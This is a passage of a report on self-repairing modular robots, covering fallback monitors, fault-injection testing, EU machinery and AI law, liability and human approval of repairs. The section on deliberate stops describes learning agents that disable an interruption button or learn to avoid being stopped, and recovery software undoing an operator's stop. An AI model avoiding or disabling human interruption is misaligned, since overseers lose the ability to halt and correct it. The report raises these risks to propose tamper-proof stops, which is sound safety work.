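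The fallback should be simple because longer programs contain more mistakes. Althoff and colleagues cite estimates of about ten defects per 1,000 lines of thoroughly tested code, and about one after extreme further testing. At the higher rate, a 50,000-line control system would contain around 500 defects. A 500-line monitor is short enough for the extreme testing, and would then have a good chance of containing no defects.

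Sartaj and colleagues recommend a check before the robot acts. Designers of self-adapting software often use a loop much like the recovery loop described at the start. A recent extension adds a step called "Legitimate" between planning and action, where the software verifies that the plan is safe. Sartaj and colleagues also propose that every step include a measure of its uncertainty. This would help a damaged robot, because the best gait for a missing foot may be a bad one if the whole leg is gone. These are research proposals, and Sartaj and colleagues list verifying adaptive behaviour among the open problems.

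Fallbacks can fail because they have to work on the damaged body too. Stopping is safe for IMPROV, which has a fixed base and brakes in its joints. A walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over, and a flying one can't stop. Each new shape may need a different fallback, which must also be verified, though verifying one simple action is easier than verifying everything the robot might do.

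The fallback may also be designed to save the task rather than to protect people. When one of Yu and colleagues' metamachines falls over, its software automatically switches from walking to a self-righting policy for 1.5 to 5 seconds, depending on the body. Each joint may turn up to about 69 degrees either side of its neutral position while the robot walks, but up to 180 degrees while it rights itself, so the fallback could be more dangerous than walking to a person standing beside it.

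A monitor also has to act early enough. If it waits until the robot tips past a certain angle, it may be too late to prevent the fall. IMPROV avoids this by verifying the stop before the robot starts to move. It can do this because its model predicts the next fraction of a second, but that prediction is least reliable just after damage.

### Testing the recovery system

None of these checks shows that the recovery software will respond correctly to real damage. That software seldom runs in normal use, so its own faults can stay hidden for years. Engineers can test it by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose and recording how the robot responds.

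Sartaj and colleagues found few studies that test self-adaptive behaviour. They call for tests of each step in the loop as well as the whole loop. Both are needed because a robot can diagnose a fault in the wrong leg and still happen to choose a gait that works, and a test that records only whether it walked again would count this as a success.

#### Injected faults

The twelve-module robot in the reliability calculations needed coverage of about 99.3%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 427 injected faults with no wrong responses.

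The mix of faults in a test also has to resemble the mix in real use. Suppose a robot recovers from 80% of loose connectors and from every flat battery. A test with equal numbers of each would give a coverage of 90%, but if nine in ten faults in real use are loose connectors, the true coverage is 82%.

Cutting a module's power is the easiest fault to inject, and many of the demonstrations described earlier used it. A fuller set of faults would also include jammed joints, loose connectors, false sensor readings and late messages. Messages sent over the metamachines' Wi-Fi link could arrive late or out of order. Yu and colleagues imitated the delay in training by having the simulated robot repeat its previous command half the time. A tougher test would cut the connection for several seconds while the robot was trying to recover.

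Engineers can inject thousands of faults in simulation, then repeat some with the real electronics and a few on the whole robot. Sartaj and colleagues warn that tests do not transfer easily between these stages, because the sensors and timing differ. Physical tests are therefore most useful where they can show whether the simulation predicted the response correctly. After a software update, engineers have to repeat at least the tests whose results the change could affect.

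#### False alarms

Some tests should use robots with no faults. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours of operation without a false alarm. Ten robots running day and night could complete this in 12.5 days. The tests should include events that resemble damage, such as a heavy load, a slippery floor or a person holding a leg.

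Borderline signals need particular attention. As a person approached IMPROV, the result of its check switched rapidly between safe and unsafe. This did no harm because the arm settled at a lower speed. But if a modular robot's fault detector did the same, the robot might repeatedly detach and reattach a healthy module. Engineers can test for this by holding a sensor reading close to the alarm threshold and counting how many repairs the robot begins.

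#### Repeated damage

A robot that has recovered once goes into the next emergency with fewer spares and a different body. The order of the failures may also matter. A robot with twelve modules has 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs of failures, and testing them all at five minutes each takes 11 hours. Testing all 1,320 ordered triples takes 110 hours.

These tests should also compare the robot with its original specification. Suppose an alarm sounds when the robot's speed falls 30% below its recent average. Three separate faults could reduce the speed from 0.30 to 0.22, then 0.16, then 0.12 metres per second. Each drop is less than 30%, so the alarm never sounds, although the robot has lost 60% of its original speed.

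#### Damage during a repair

A second fault can also occur before the first repair is complete. For the seven-module snake, engineers could make each of the six working modules fail during each of the seven moves, which gives 42 tests. In each test, the robot has to finish the repair, return to its previous shape or hold its position safely. If a module fails halfway round a corner, holding position may be the only option left.

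Some robots have to experiment before they can recover, and faults can occur during that time too. Sartaj and colleagues give the example of a robot that never changes speed and so has no data on its own inertia. It may have to try a few movements to plan well, and the designers must ensure that these do not endanger the robot or its surroundings. A useful test would weaken a joint further during those movements and record whether the robot stops experimenting.

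Engineers should also send a stop command at every point where they inject a fault. An operator may press the stop button while a module is hanging from a single connector, and cutting all power then could make the module fall.

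## What law and standards require when a machine changes itself

When a robot changes its own body after sale, engineers need to know which of their tests still apply. There is also the legal question of whether it is still the same product and, if not, who must show that the new one is safe. The main EU rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027.

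Most of the robots described so far would be exempt, because the regulation does not cover machines built specially for research and temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes machines built for the military or police, and leaves aircraft largely to aviation law. It would apply if a company sold a self-repairing robot to a warehouse or a builder.

Before selling such a robot, the manufacturer has to assess its risks, show that it meets the essential health and safety requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The manufacturer can do all of this itself for most machines, but for a few it needs a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has designated.

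### The test for a substantial modification

A change after sale requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, all of these conditions must hold:

- Something changes the machine by physical or digital means.
- The change comes after the machine has gone on sale or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety, by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
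- The machine now needs either new guards or protective devices that its safety control system must be modified to handle, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

The last condition excludes some changes that clearly make a robot more dangerous. In the earlier example, a weak front leg increased a walking robot's stopping distance from 19 to 32 cm. Lowering its speed limit from 0.7 to about 0.53 metres per second would restore the original distance. That remedy adds no guard and does not involve stability or strength, so on a literal reading the weak leg is not a substantial change, even though the robot would be more dangerous until somebody lowered the limit.

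The table applies the test to three kinds of recovery.

| Change | Did the manufacturer foresee it? | Is there a new hazard or greater risk? | Does the robot need new protection of the kinds listed? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identical module replaces a dead one | Yes, if it sells spares or describes the swap | No, if the module and connectors are sound | No | Not substantial |
| The robot adopts a new gait after losing a leg | It planned the recovery, but perhaps not this gait | Probably, since balance and stopping distance change | Possibly, if the robot now tips over easily | Unclear |
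| The robot takes a shape that the manufacturer never listed | It planned rearrangement, but not this shape | Often | Often, for a taller or longer body | Substantial, if the manufacturer had to foresee the particular shape |

The module swap is closest to ordinary maintenance. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), repairs are not substantial modifications if the machine still meets the safety requirements afterwards. A replacement with a stronger motor or newer software would need closer assessment, as would an addition like the Truss Link robot's walking stick, which made the robot faster on average but much less predictable.

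It is debatable whether the new gait counts as a modification of the machine. A policy trained before sale to cope with a missing leg is still the software that the manufacturer installed. The case for calling it a modification is stronger for the six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues built, because that robot revises its stored predictions as it tries out gaits. Losing the leg is certainly a physical change, but the definition seems to be meant more for deliberate alterations than for accidents.

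### What the manufacturer foresaw

The words "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer" matter most for these robots, because a change the manufacturer foresaw can't be a substantial modification, even if the result is dangerous.

The Machinery Regulation does not specify how precisely a manufacturer must foresee a change to keep it from counting as a substantial modification. A company that sells five-module robots with about 110 billion possible bodies knows that they will rearrange themselves, but it can't have considered every body. If foreseeing the ability to rearrange is enough, no rearrangement that the robot makes by design will count as a substantial modification. If the manufacturer must have foreseen the particular body, almost any unlisted body might count.

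Even under the looser reading, a manufacturer's original risk assessment has to include hazards that it could foresee at the time of sale as part of the machine's intended evolution. A manufacturer that claims to have planned for every shape should therefore have assessed them all. It could do this by class, for example by showing that every permitted shape has a low enough centre of mass and no unsupported arm longer than five modules. A sensible compromise would be to treat a change as foreseen only if it falls within a class that the manufacturer assessed.

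The definition depends on what the manufacturer actually foresaw, not on what a careful manufacturer would have foreseen. A company might therefore gain by leaving awkward shapes out of its documents, so that responsibility for them passes to the customer. Other parts of the regulation limit this tactic by requiring the manufacturer to consider misuse it could reasonably foresee and to design the machine to prevent dangerous abnormal use.

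### When nobody made the change

Anyone who carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. Non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expects the new definitions to require people who modify machinery to assess the risk.

The Machinery Regulation imposes these duties on a "natural or legal person", meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company, so they cannot fall on the robot itself. If a warehouse manager orders a robot to take a new shape, the company that employs the manager is the obvious candidate for these duties. If the robot rearranges itself without being ordered to, because a module has failed, the change could still count as a substantial modification, since the definition does not mention who makes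 the change. But no person has clearly carried it out, so it is uncertain who must do the new assessment.

Another rule narrows this gap: control systems must not let a machine modify its own settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space. If a robot working as designed gives itself a dangerous shape, that is good evidence that its control system did not meet the requirements when the manufacturer sold it. The manufacturer would then be responsible for the original defect, whoever is considered to have made the change.

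That argument is weaker if the owner has disabled a limit or added modules from another supplier. It also doesn't help with a shape that is safe in itself but needs a new assessment for a different workplace. A contract could name the person responsible for each reconfiguration, but it would not necessarily bind the authorities.

### Self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess two categories of products that use machine learning. The first is safety components, sold separately, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The second is machines with such systems built in, although the requirement covers only those systems. According to the European Parliament's *Revision of the Machinery Directive (REFIT)*, lawmakers agreed to make outside assessment compulsory for only six categories.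 The other four include vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that continue to learn after sale, or it could also include systems that learned their behaviour in training and then stayed fixed. NASA's F-15 controllers illustrate the difference, although aircraft come under other rules. The 2006 networks, which learned in flight, would qualify on either reading, but the fixed 1999 network would qualify only on the broader one.

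The word "evolving" supports the narrow reading, as do the regulation's references to a "learning phase" and the preamble's description of machines that can learn to perform new actions. But one of the regulation's reasons for putting a category on the strictest list is uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. That uncertainty also applies to fixed networks, because engineers may be unable to predict how one will respond to an unfamiliar fault. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but it would exempt many learned recovery policies, including some that are hard to test.

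Official guidance has not yet settled the matter. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a web page from a company that sells compliance software, tracks the progress of the guide that an editorial group is preparing with the European Commission. As of November 2026, four chapters were available, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. In October, the group had not fully approved its draft on safety functions that use AI. The Commission confirmed that even a finished guide would not be binding, according to the draft minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

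### Is recovery a safety function?

Neither category applies unless the learned system ensures a safety function. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Many recovery policies exist mainly to keep the robot working. For example, a policy that only helps a delivery robot with a bad leg finish its round does not protect people.

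The same learned policy could also stop a 68 kg robot from falling on someone. If the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on the policy to prevent this, the policy is a safety function. The manufacturer could avoid that classification by adding a simple program that makes the robot sit down whenever it loses a leg, and relying on that program in the risk assessment instead. The learned policy would then take over only after the simple program had made the situation safe. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason to use the arrangement of monitor and fallback described earlier, which is also good engineering practice.

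The separation has to exist in the robot's actual operation as well as in its documentation. On a staircase, sitting down might be the most dangerous thing the robot could do, and the learned policy would be keeping it from falling. The manufacturer would then be wrong to call the policy a convenience feature, because the robot's safety would depend on it.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses a slightly different test. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the preamble, systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or better performance do not have a safety function. However,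 a recovery policy built only for performance could still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

### Stopping and restarting

Several general requirements of the Machinery Regulation apply whether or not a robot learns, and they would greatly affect the robots described in this report.

Once a machine has stopped normally, power to the motors concerned must be cut off. If the robot's modules share power, this includes any supply from neighbouring modules. If the robot has to keep its motors powered to hold a position, the control system must monitor and maintain the stop. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. This rule is useful for modular robots because a severed leg module may still be able to move.

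An emergency stop must act as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and parts must not fall off. Cutting all power could violate both requirements if the robot is balancing on two legs or halfway through a repair. A faulty radio link must not lead to a hazardous situation. The metamachine whose policy ran on a separate computer over Wi-Fi would therefore need to respond safely if it lost the connection.

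A person must normally operate a control deliberately to restart a machine or significantly change its operating conditions. In automatic mode, the machine may do either by itself if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot could therefore lawfully resume work after a repair without anyone operating a control, but the manufacturer would have to show that this was safe for each form the robot might take after the repair.

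Where software ensures a safety function in an autonomous, self-evolving machine, the regulation also requires that data on its safety-related decisions can be recorded and kept for a year. Logs of interventions and of new safety software versions must be available for five years. These records could show why a robot changed shape if the change involved its safety system, but a change made by an ordinary recovery policy might leave no such record.

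Where relevant, autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate what they are going to do, and why, in terms operators can understand. A robot that tries gaits without diagnosing its damage could announce the next gait, but it could give only a limited explanation, such as a drop in speed.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and override its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, which would be impossible when a control policy has to respond to a failed joint within a fraction of a second.

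The human oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act now applies only indirectly to robots covered by the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that regulation to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the practical effect as an exclusion of technical obligations.

Instead, the European Commission must use delegated acts to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. These must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to AI in other products from the same date, and to other high-risk uses, such as certain biometric systems, from 2 December 2027.

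If the Commission uses all the time available, the Machinery Regulation will apply for more than 18 months without these additions. Its rules on stopping and correcting machines will be in force, so people will still have some control. But a manufacturer designing a robot in early 2027 can't yet know exactly what the robot's operators must be able to understand and override by late 2028.

The new requirements will also depend on how recovery software is classified. Under Article 6 of the AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and that product needs third-party assessment. The term "self-evolving" is undefined, and if it is read narrowly, a fixed recovery policy might not need that assessment and so might not be subject to the oversight duty either.

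### Liability for later changes

Liability law decides who pays for injuries that safety law fails to prevent. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) covers products, including software, that go on sale or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, and that cause was within their control. Anyone else who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service is liable as a manufacturer.

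Suppose a robot's planner chooses a tall, unstable body and the robot falls on a worker. Because the manufacturer wrote the planner, it would have difficulty arguing that the defect arose only after sale. The directive also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to learn or gain new features after sale affects its safety. If the owner had installed another company's planner without the manufacturer's consent, the case against the owner or that company would be stronger.

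The directive addresses changes made without human intervention more explicitly than the Machinery Regulation does. According to the directive's preamble, an AI system's continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification, and the changed product then counts as newly supplied. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product is supplied, so a substantial modification restarts that period. If a robot changed substantially in its ninth year, whoever is liable could therefore face claims until its nineteenth. It is less certain whether a mechanical rearrangement has the same effect, since the preamble mentions software updates and learning.

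To decide whether a modification is substantial, the directive first uses the test in product safety law, so the dispute about what a manufacturer foresaw also affects liability. A manufacturer does not escape liability by showing that it planned the change. Showing this could even help the injured person, because a planned change is more clearly within the manufacturer's control.

### What the standards add

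Laws set general requirements, and technical standards give the details, such as test methods. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This appeals to manufacturers because it gives them a clear target.

The standards for robots that change themselves are still incomplete. In April 2026, according to the European Commission's draft minutes, reviewers were checking about 670 existing machinery standards against the new regulation. The Commission planned to add restrictions where a standard did not cover new requirements, including those on AI. Participants were concerned about partial coverage. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until harmonised standards are available, manufacturers should base risk assessments on current technical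 standards and also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

The best-known robot safety standard is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its 2025 edition has one part for industrial robots and another for the applications and work cells that include them. This division suits a factory arm because one company makes the arm and another, the integrator, installs it with its gripper, fences and sensors and assesses the result. If a robot later changes its reach or strength, that assessment may no longer hold, even if nothing else in the cell has changed. For example, fences set for a reach of one metre would be too close if the arm added a module that extended its reach to 1.6 metres.

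A separate draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, including legged ones. These robots need different rules because they can fall when they lose power. Damage or repair could change which standard's assumptions a robot fits. For example, a six-legged robot can stand still with its motors locked, but after losing several legs it might have to balance continuously.

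### The cost of repeating the assessment

In the earlier availability example, a robot that failed once in 100 hours and recovered in an hour was in working order about 99% of the time. If every recovery produces a new shape that needs a week's assessment before the robot may work again, availability falls to 100 working hours in every 269, or 37%. That is worse than waiting for a technician, which gave 58%.

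The type of assessment affects the cost. For machines outside the special categories, the person responsible can assess the machine without a notified body. For the two machine-learning categories, the Machinery Regulation offers three options: a notified body can examine a representative type, examine each machine, or approve and supervise the manufacturer's whole quality system. Examining one type is awkward when the same modules can form billions of bodies. Approving the quality system seems more suitable because it focuses on how the manufacturer designs and checks its products.

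Reusing earlier assessments would reduce the burden further, and EU law already allows some of this. According to the preamble, a person who modifies one machine in an assembly need not repeat tests on the machines that the change does not affect. The European Commission's draft minutes also describe a supplementary certificate for machines with valid certificates under the old directive, which covers only the new AI or cybersecurity requirements.

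For modular robots, this would mean keeping the evidence about each module's battery, wiring and motor, and reassessing only what depends on the new body. If that cut the assessment from a week to 20 hours, the robot's availability would be about 83%. The legal obstacle is that the preamble refers to an assembly of machines, and a module that can't do a job by itself may not count as a machine. The engineering obstacle is larger, because balance, reach and stopping distance depend on the whole body, and reusing evidence works least well for them.

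If the checking software were certified once, as Althoff and colleagues suggested for the IMPROV arm, each new arrangement of modules would need only an automatic check. But regulators would have to accept a machine's assessment of itself, including the assumption that its modules are undamaged.

### Approving changes in advance

US regulation of medical software offers a possible model. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved device has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, US law has explicitly allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

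The FDA's December 2024 guidance for medical devices that use AI recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device have three parts. The plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. It should also state whether the software will make a change automatically or whether people have to take part. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

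A plan for a walking robot might allow it to keep walking after losing one leg, provided it uses a gait from a tested family and moves at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The plan could require the robot to pass a balance test and a stopping test before it returns to work, and to shut down if it fails either. For a modular robot, the plan could permit any body of up to five modules that meets set limits on height, load and joint strength.

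If an outside authority examined a manufacturer's plan listing the shapes its robot could take, that plan would largely settle what the manufacturer had foreseen. The company would gain nothing by leaving out a shape it wanted the robot to use, and changes within the plan would not need repeated assessments.

The comparison is limited because manufacturers can usually test a software update before releasing it, whereas a damaged robot needs its new gait immediately. Copies of the same program are also identical, but two robots that have each lost a leg may have different hidden damage. A robot's plan would therefore have to rely more on tests the damaged robot runs on itself.

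Similarly, under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the original assessment. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to carry some of the Act's provisions over into the Machinery Regulation, but not Article 43. Unless the Commission or lawmakers add a similar rule, manufacturers of self-changing robots will have to rely on the less precise word "foreseen".

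## Which repairs a human should approve

A plan approved in advance can limit how a robot changes, but someone still has to decide which repairs the robot should make alone and which a person should approve first. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they have different robots in mind.

### The case for robots that maintain themselves

Wyder and colleagues, who built the Truss Link robots, doubt that engineers will be able to maintain growing numbers of increasingly complex robots, and conclude that robots must learn to sustain themselves physically. Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory, makes the same case in Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*. He asks who will take care of the machines that people increasingly depend on, and answers, "We can't rely on humans to maintain these machines." He acknowledges that self-reproducing robots bring to mind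 "some bad sci-fi scenarios", but doesn't propose a safeguard.

Large numbers of machines alone don't mean that people can't maintain them, since mechanics already maintain more than a billion vehicles. A labour shortage would be a reason to have machines do the repair work, but it wouldn't justify letting them decide which repairs to make. In 2014, for example, a Canadian robot called Dextre replaced a faulty camera on the International Space Station. Operators on the ground guided it, according to an article in Communications of the ACM from around 2015.

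Distance is a better argument. In the same article, David Johan Christensen of the Technical University of Denmark says that physical self-repair could become critical in space or under water, where nobody is around to help. Jean-Baptiste Mouret, who worked on the six-legged robot that learns new gaits, describes a two-stage recovery in which the damaged robot limps back to its base and a "mother robot" later rebuilds it or makes new modules. This would also help with oversight, because the lasting changes would happen at the base, where a person could inspect them.

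Alan Winfield, a roboticist quoted in the article, liked the modular approach but said engineers could not yet build modules that were reliable and flexible enough. The laboratory demonstrations since then were too short to measure how often modules fail in long use, so they do not resolve that doubt.

### The case for keeping people in control

In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues consider robots that reproduce and evolve. An automated factory would build each new robot from a digital description, made by mixing or randomly altering the descriptions of earlier robots. Engineers would design the process but have much less influence over the robots it produced.

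The paper warns that such robots could multiply until they used up local space, energy or materials, or become so capable that they arranged people's lives for them. Neither risk has much to do with a robot that only replaces its own broken leg. A third risk, which is closer to self-repair, is that evolution might favour robots that do their task in harmful ways, such as dismantling houses for the stones or cutting up car tyres for the rubber. Similarly, a system that judges repairs only by how much speed they restore could take a part that somebody else needs.

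Eiben and colleagues' main remedy is to let robots reproduce only in central facilities. These could limit the number of robots made each day, test each one before release and halt production with a "kill switch". They accept that their concerns may seem far-fetched and that nobody can yet predict how robots would evolve in the real world, but they argue that waiting until problems arise would probably be too late.

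Their proposal is compatible with much of what Lipson wants. A robot could fit its own spares without asking anyone, provided the spares came from a facility that had tested them. The conflict is over robots that take parts from their surroundings or from other robots, as Wyder and colleagues propose, because those parts would not have been tested at the facility.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports more direct control, though it is about AI agents in general. It recommends that operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using controls the agent cannot tamper with. It also recommends graduated interventions, from slowing an agent down to shutting it off. These would suit a damaged robot, for which a sudden shutdown may be the most dangerous option.

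### When a deliberate stop looks like a fault

A recovery system could unintentionally undo a stop. Suppose an operator cuts the power to one module because a worker's sleeve has caught in it, and the module stops communicating. Under the six-second rule in the York trial, its neighbours would treat it as failed and start to pull it away. In a robot whose modules share power, as Mori3's do, the neighbours might supply it with current, and its motor could start again.

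A less obvious problem is that a program can learn to avoid being interrupted. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds for testing learning programs, includes one in which the route to the goal crosses an interruption square. An agent that enters the square has a 50% chance of never reaching its goal. It can first press a button that disables the interruption, so a program that learns only to reach the goal will learn to press it. The aim is to design agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption.

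Whether a robot learns to avoid human interruption depends partly on its learning method. Q-learning rates an action by the best result that could follow it, so an interruption need not count against the action. Sarsa, a related method, uses what the robot actually did next, so the robot can learn to avoid places where people tend to interrupt it.

Cully and colleagues' gait-learning robot could have a version of this problem. If an operator stopped it one second into a five-second trial, it would record about a fifth of the usual distance and lower its estimates for that gait and similar ones. After several such stops, it would favour gaits nobody had interrupted, whether or not they suited the damage. Designers could prevent this by discarding every trial that a person stopped.

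The best protection against a recovery system that works around stops is a stop function it cannot alter. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop to be always available and to override all other functions. The stop must stay in effect until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The Singapore document similarly recommends that shutdown mechanisms operate outside the agent's reasoning loop.

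In a modular robot, each module could have a separate circuit that disconnects its motor from every power source, including neighbouring modules. The circuit would leave enough power for a signal meaning "stopped by a person", which the recovery software could read but not change. Neighbouring modules could then distinguish a stopped module from a failed one.

#### Stopping safely and in time

Under the ISO standard, a person should not have to consider the consequences before pressing the button, so the machine needs a safe way to stop whatever it is doing. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a two-legged robot. The software cannot block the stop, but it chooses how the robot stops by making two estimates of whether it can still come to a standstill upright. If both remain favourable over several consecutive readings,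 the robot tries to stop on its feet. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which resists movement, and falls.

The upright stop succeeded in 96.4% of about 180,000 simulated trials that began from unfamiliar movements. In another 590 simulated trials, the researchers triggered the stop near the riskiest moment of a movement. It failed in nine of the 510 trials with the easier movements and in 45 of the 50 with the hardest. The researchers train the system once for each robot model, on the assumption that the body stays the same. A robot that had lost an arm or gained a longer leg would need its stop tested again.

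A robot also has to react before it reaches the person. Some AI agents that control robots can't reconsider an action until the robot has finished it. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent set conditions that interrupt its own actions, such as a person coming within 0.3 metres of the robot's base. With the best control policy tested, the share of simulated scenes in which the robot touched a person fell from 38.7% to 18.7%. That is still far too much contact for a workplace, so these interrupts can supplement an independent stop but can't replace it.

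### Stopping a robot that has split

A robot that breaks apart may leave several working machines, as one of the Truss Link robots did when it fell. Yu and colleagues consider this an advantage in their metamachines, because a detached module could return home by itself. But anyone trying to stop the robot would then have to stop each working piece.

The ISO standard defines the span of control of an emergency stop as a "predetermined section of the machinery". According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a catalogue summary of the standard, the span can cover sections of a machine, a whole machine or a group of machines. These categories are hard to apply to a machine that can divide or take in new modules. If the stop signal travels only through the connectors, it won't reach a piece that has detached.

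Designers could instead define the span as a list of modules, whether or not they are connected, and give each module its own receiver. Each module would also need a regular radio signal to keep moving, so that a piece out of range would stop by itself. A single metamachine module can roll at 0.46 metres per second, so it would travel 23 cm if it waited half a second without a signal before stopping. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but cause more needless stops when the radio signal was weak.

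This rule would prevent a lost module from crawling back through a collapsed building, where radio contact is poor. An operator could relax the rule before sending the robot somewhere with no people nearby, but the robot should not be able to relax it itself.

When modules learn together, interruptions can also affect what they learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies this problem in groups of agents. In its model, the chance that an agent responds to an interruption rises towards 100% over time, because constant interruption early on could prevent the agents from learning well. That is reasonable during training, but an emergency stop on a physical robot has to work the first time. The stop circuit can halt the robot every time while the learning software ignores those stops when updating its estimates.

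If one reset restarted every piece of a robot, an operator at one end of a warehouse could restart a severed leg while a colleague was picking it up at the other end. This would be prevented if each piece had its own reset and only someone who could see that piece could use it.

### When the operator's picture is wrong

After a robot changes its shape, an operator may give it an order that suited only the old shape. Suppose a robot lengthens its arm from 1 metre to 1.6 metres to reach past a failed joint. If the shoulder joint can withstand 150 newton-metres, and the arm's own weight is ignored, the arm could hold about 15 kg at 1 metre but less than 10 kg at 1.6 metres. An operator whose screen still showed the short arm might tell the robot to lift 12 kg, which could break the joint.

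The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses a similar problem in cranes and other lifting machines. If a machine's maximum load depends on its configuration, each operating position must have a plate listing the permitted load for each configuration. A robot's control screen could similarly show the robot's current shape and its limits on load, reach and speed. After any change, the robot could stay at low speed until the operator acknowledged the new limits.

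The docking sensors in the York trial were sometimes wrong, so the display should give the time of the last confirmed reading and mark anything the robot has only inferred. When the robot is near people, a separate camera could provide an independent check. Eiben and colleagues also propose a compulsory data recorder, like an aircraft's, in case evolving robots stop sharing their data. If a repaired robot had an accident, the recorder would help investigators compare what the operator saw on the display with the robot's actual body at the time.

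### Parts from unknown sources

A robot that can use any compatible part it finds will sometimes find an unsuitable one, which might have a hidden crack, contain altered software or belong to somebody else. The Truss Link's magnetic connectors, for example, provide no check on where a link came from. The materials in each link cost more than $200, so an owner would have reason to object if another robot took one.

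The rules on lifting equipment provide a precedent for tracing parts. Under the Machinery Regulation, a separate length of lifting chain or rope must carry its manufacturer's name and address and a reference to a certificate. The certificate gives the size, construction, material, test method and maximum load. A robot module could carry the same information electronically, with a digital signature that other modules could check before accepting the module.

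A valid signature would show who made a module and that nobody had changed the signed data, but not whether the module had since been dropped or stolen. The robot would also need a record of the module's owner, past loads and repairs, and a list of modules reported stolen or unsafe. A robot out of contact would have to rely on its last copy of that list.

The robot should check a module before fully connecting it, because a bad one could short-circuit the power supply or send false messages. It could hold the module mechanically while keeping the module's power and data lines separate from its own, verify the software and then test the module's strength. For powered lifting machines, the regulation generally requires a static test at 1.25 times the maximum load. A robot could apply the same margin to a found part, with nobody nearby, by testing a part that must carry 8 kg in use with a 10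 kg load. A part that passed could still have a crack that grows with repeated use, so it would be less trustworthy than a new one with a complete record.

### Whether a human in the loop is safer

Requiring human approval for a repair can add risk because approval takes time. A radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, depending on the planets' positions, so a question and its answer take between about six and 45 minutes, even if the operator needs no time to think. A short circuit draining 400 watts from a battery with 100 watt-hours left would flatten it in 15 minutes, possibly before the answer arrived.

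Operators can also approve requests without examining them, especially when nearly all are harmless. A thousand requests at three minutes each would take 50 hours to review properly. An operator with eight hours would have less than 30 seconds for each.

Suppose that ten of those thousand changes would each cause an accident. Suppose also that each review leaves a robot standing in an aisle, and that this causes an accident in 0.3% of cases, or three in all. The figures are invented, but they show how the result depends on the quality of the review:

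| Review | Dangerous changes that get through | Accidents caused by waiting | Total accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Careful, catching eight in ten | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Hurried, catching two in ten | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Careful review halves the number of accidents, but hurried review leads to more accidents than no review at all. Hurried review may also discourage others from checking, because they think somebody already has.

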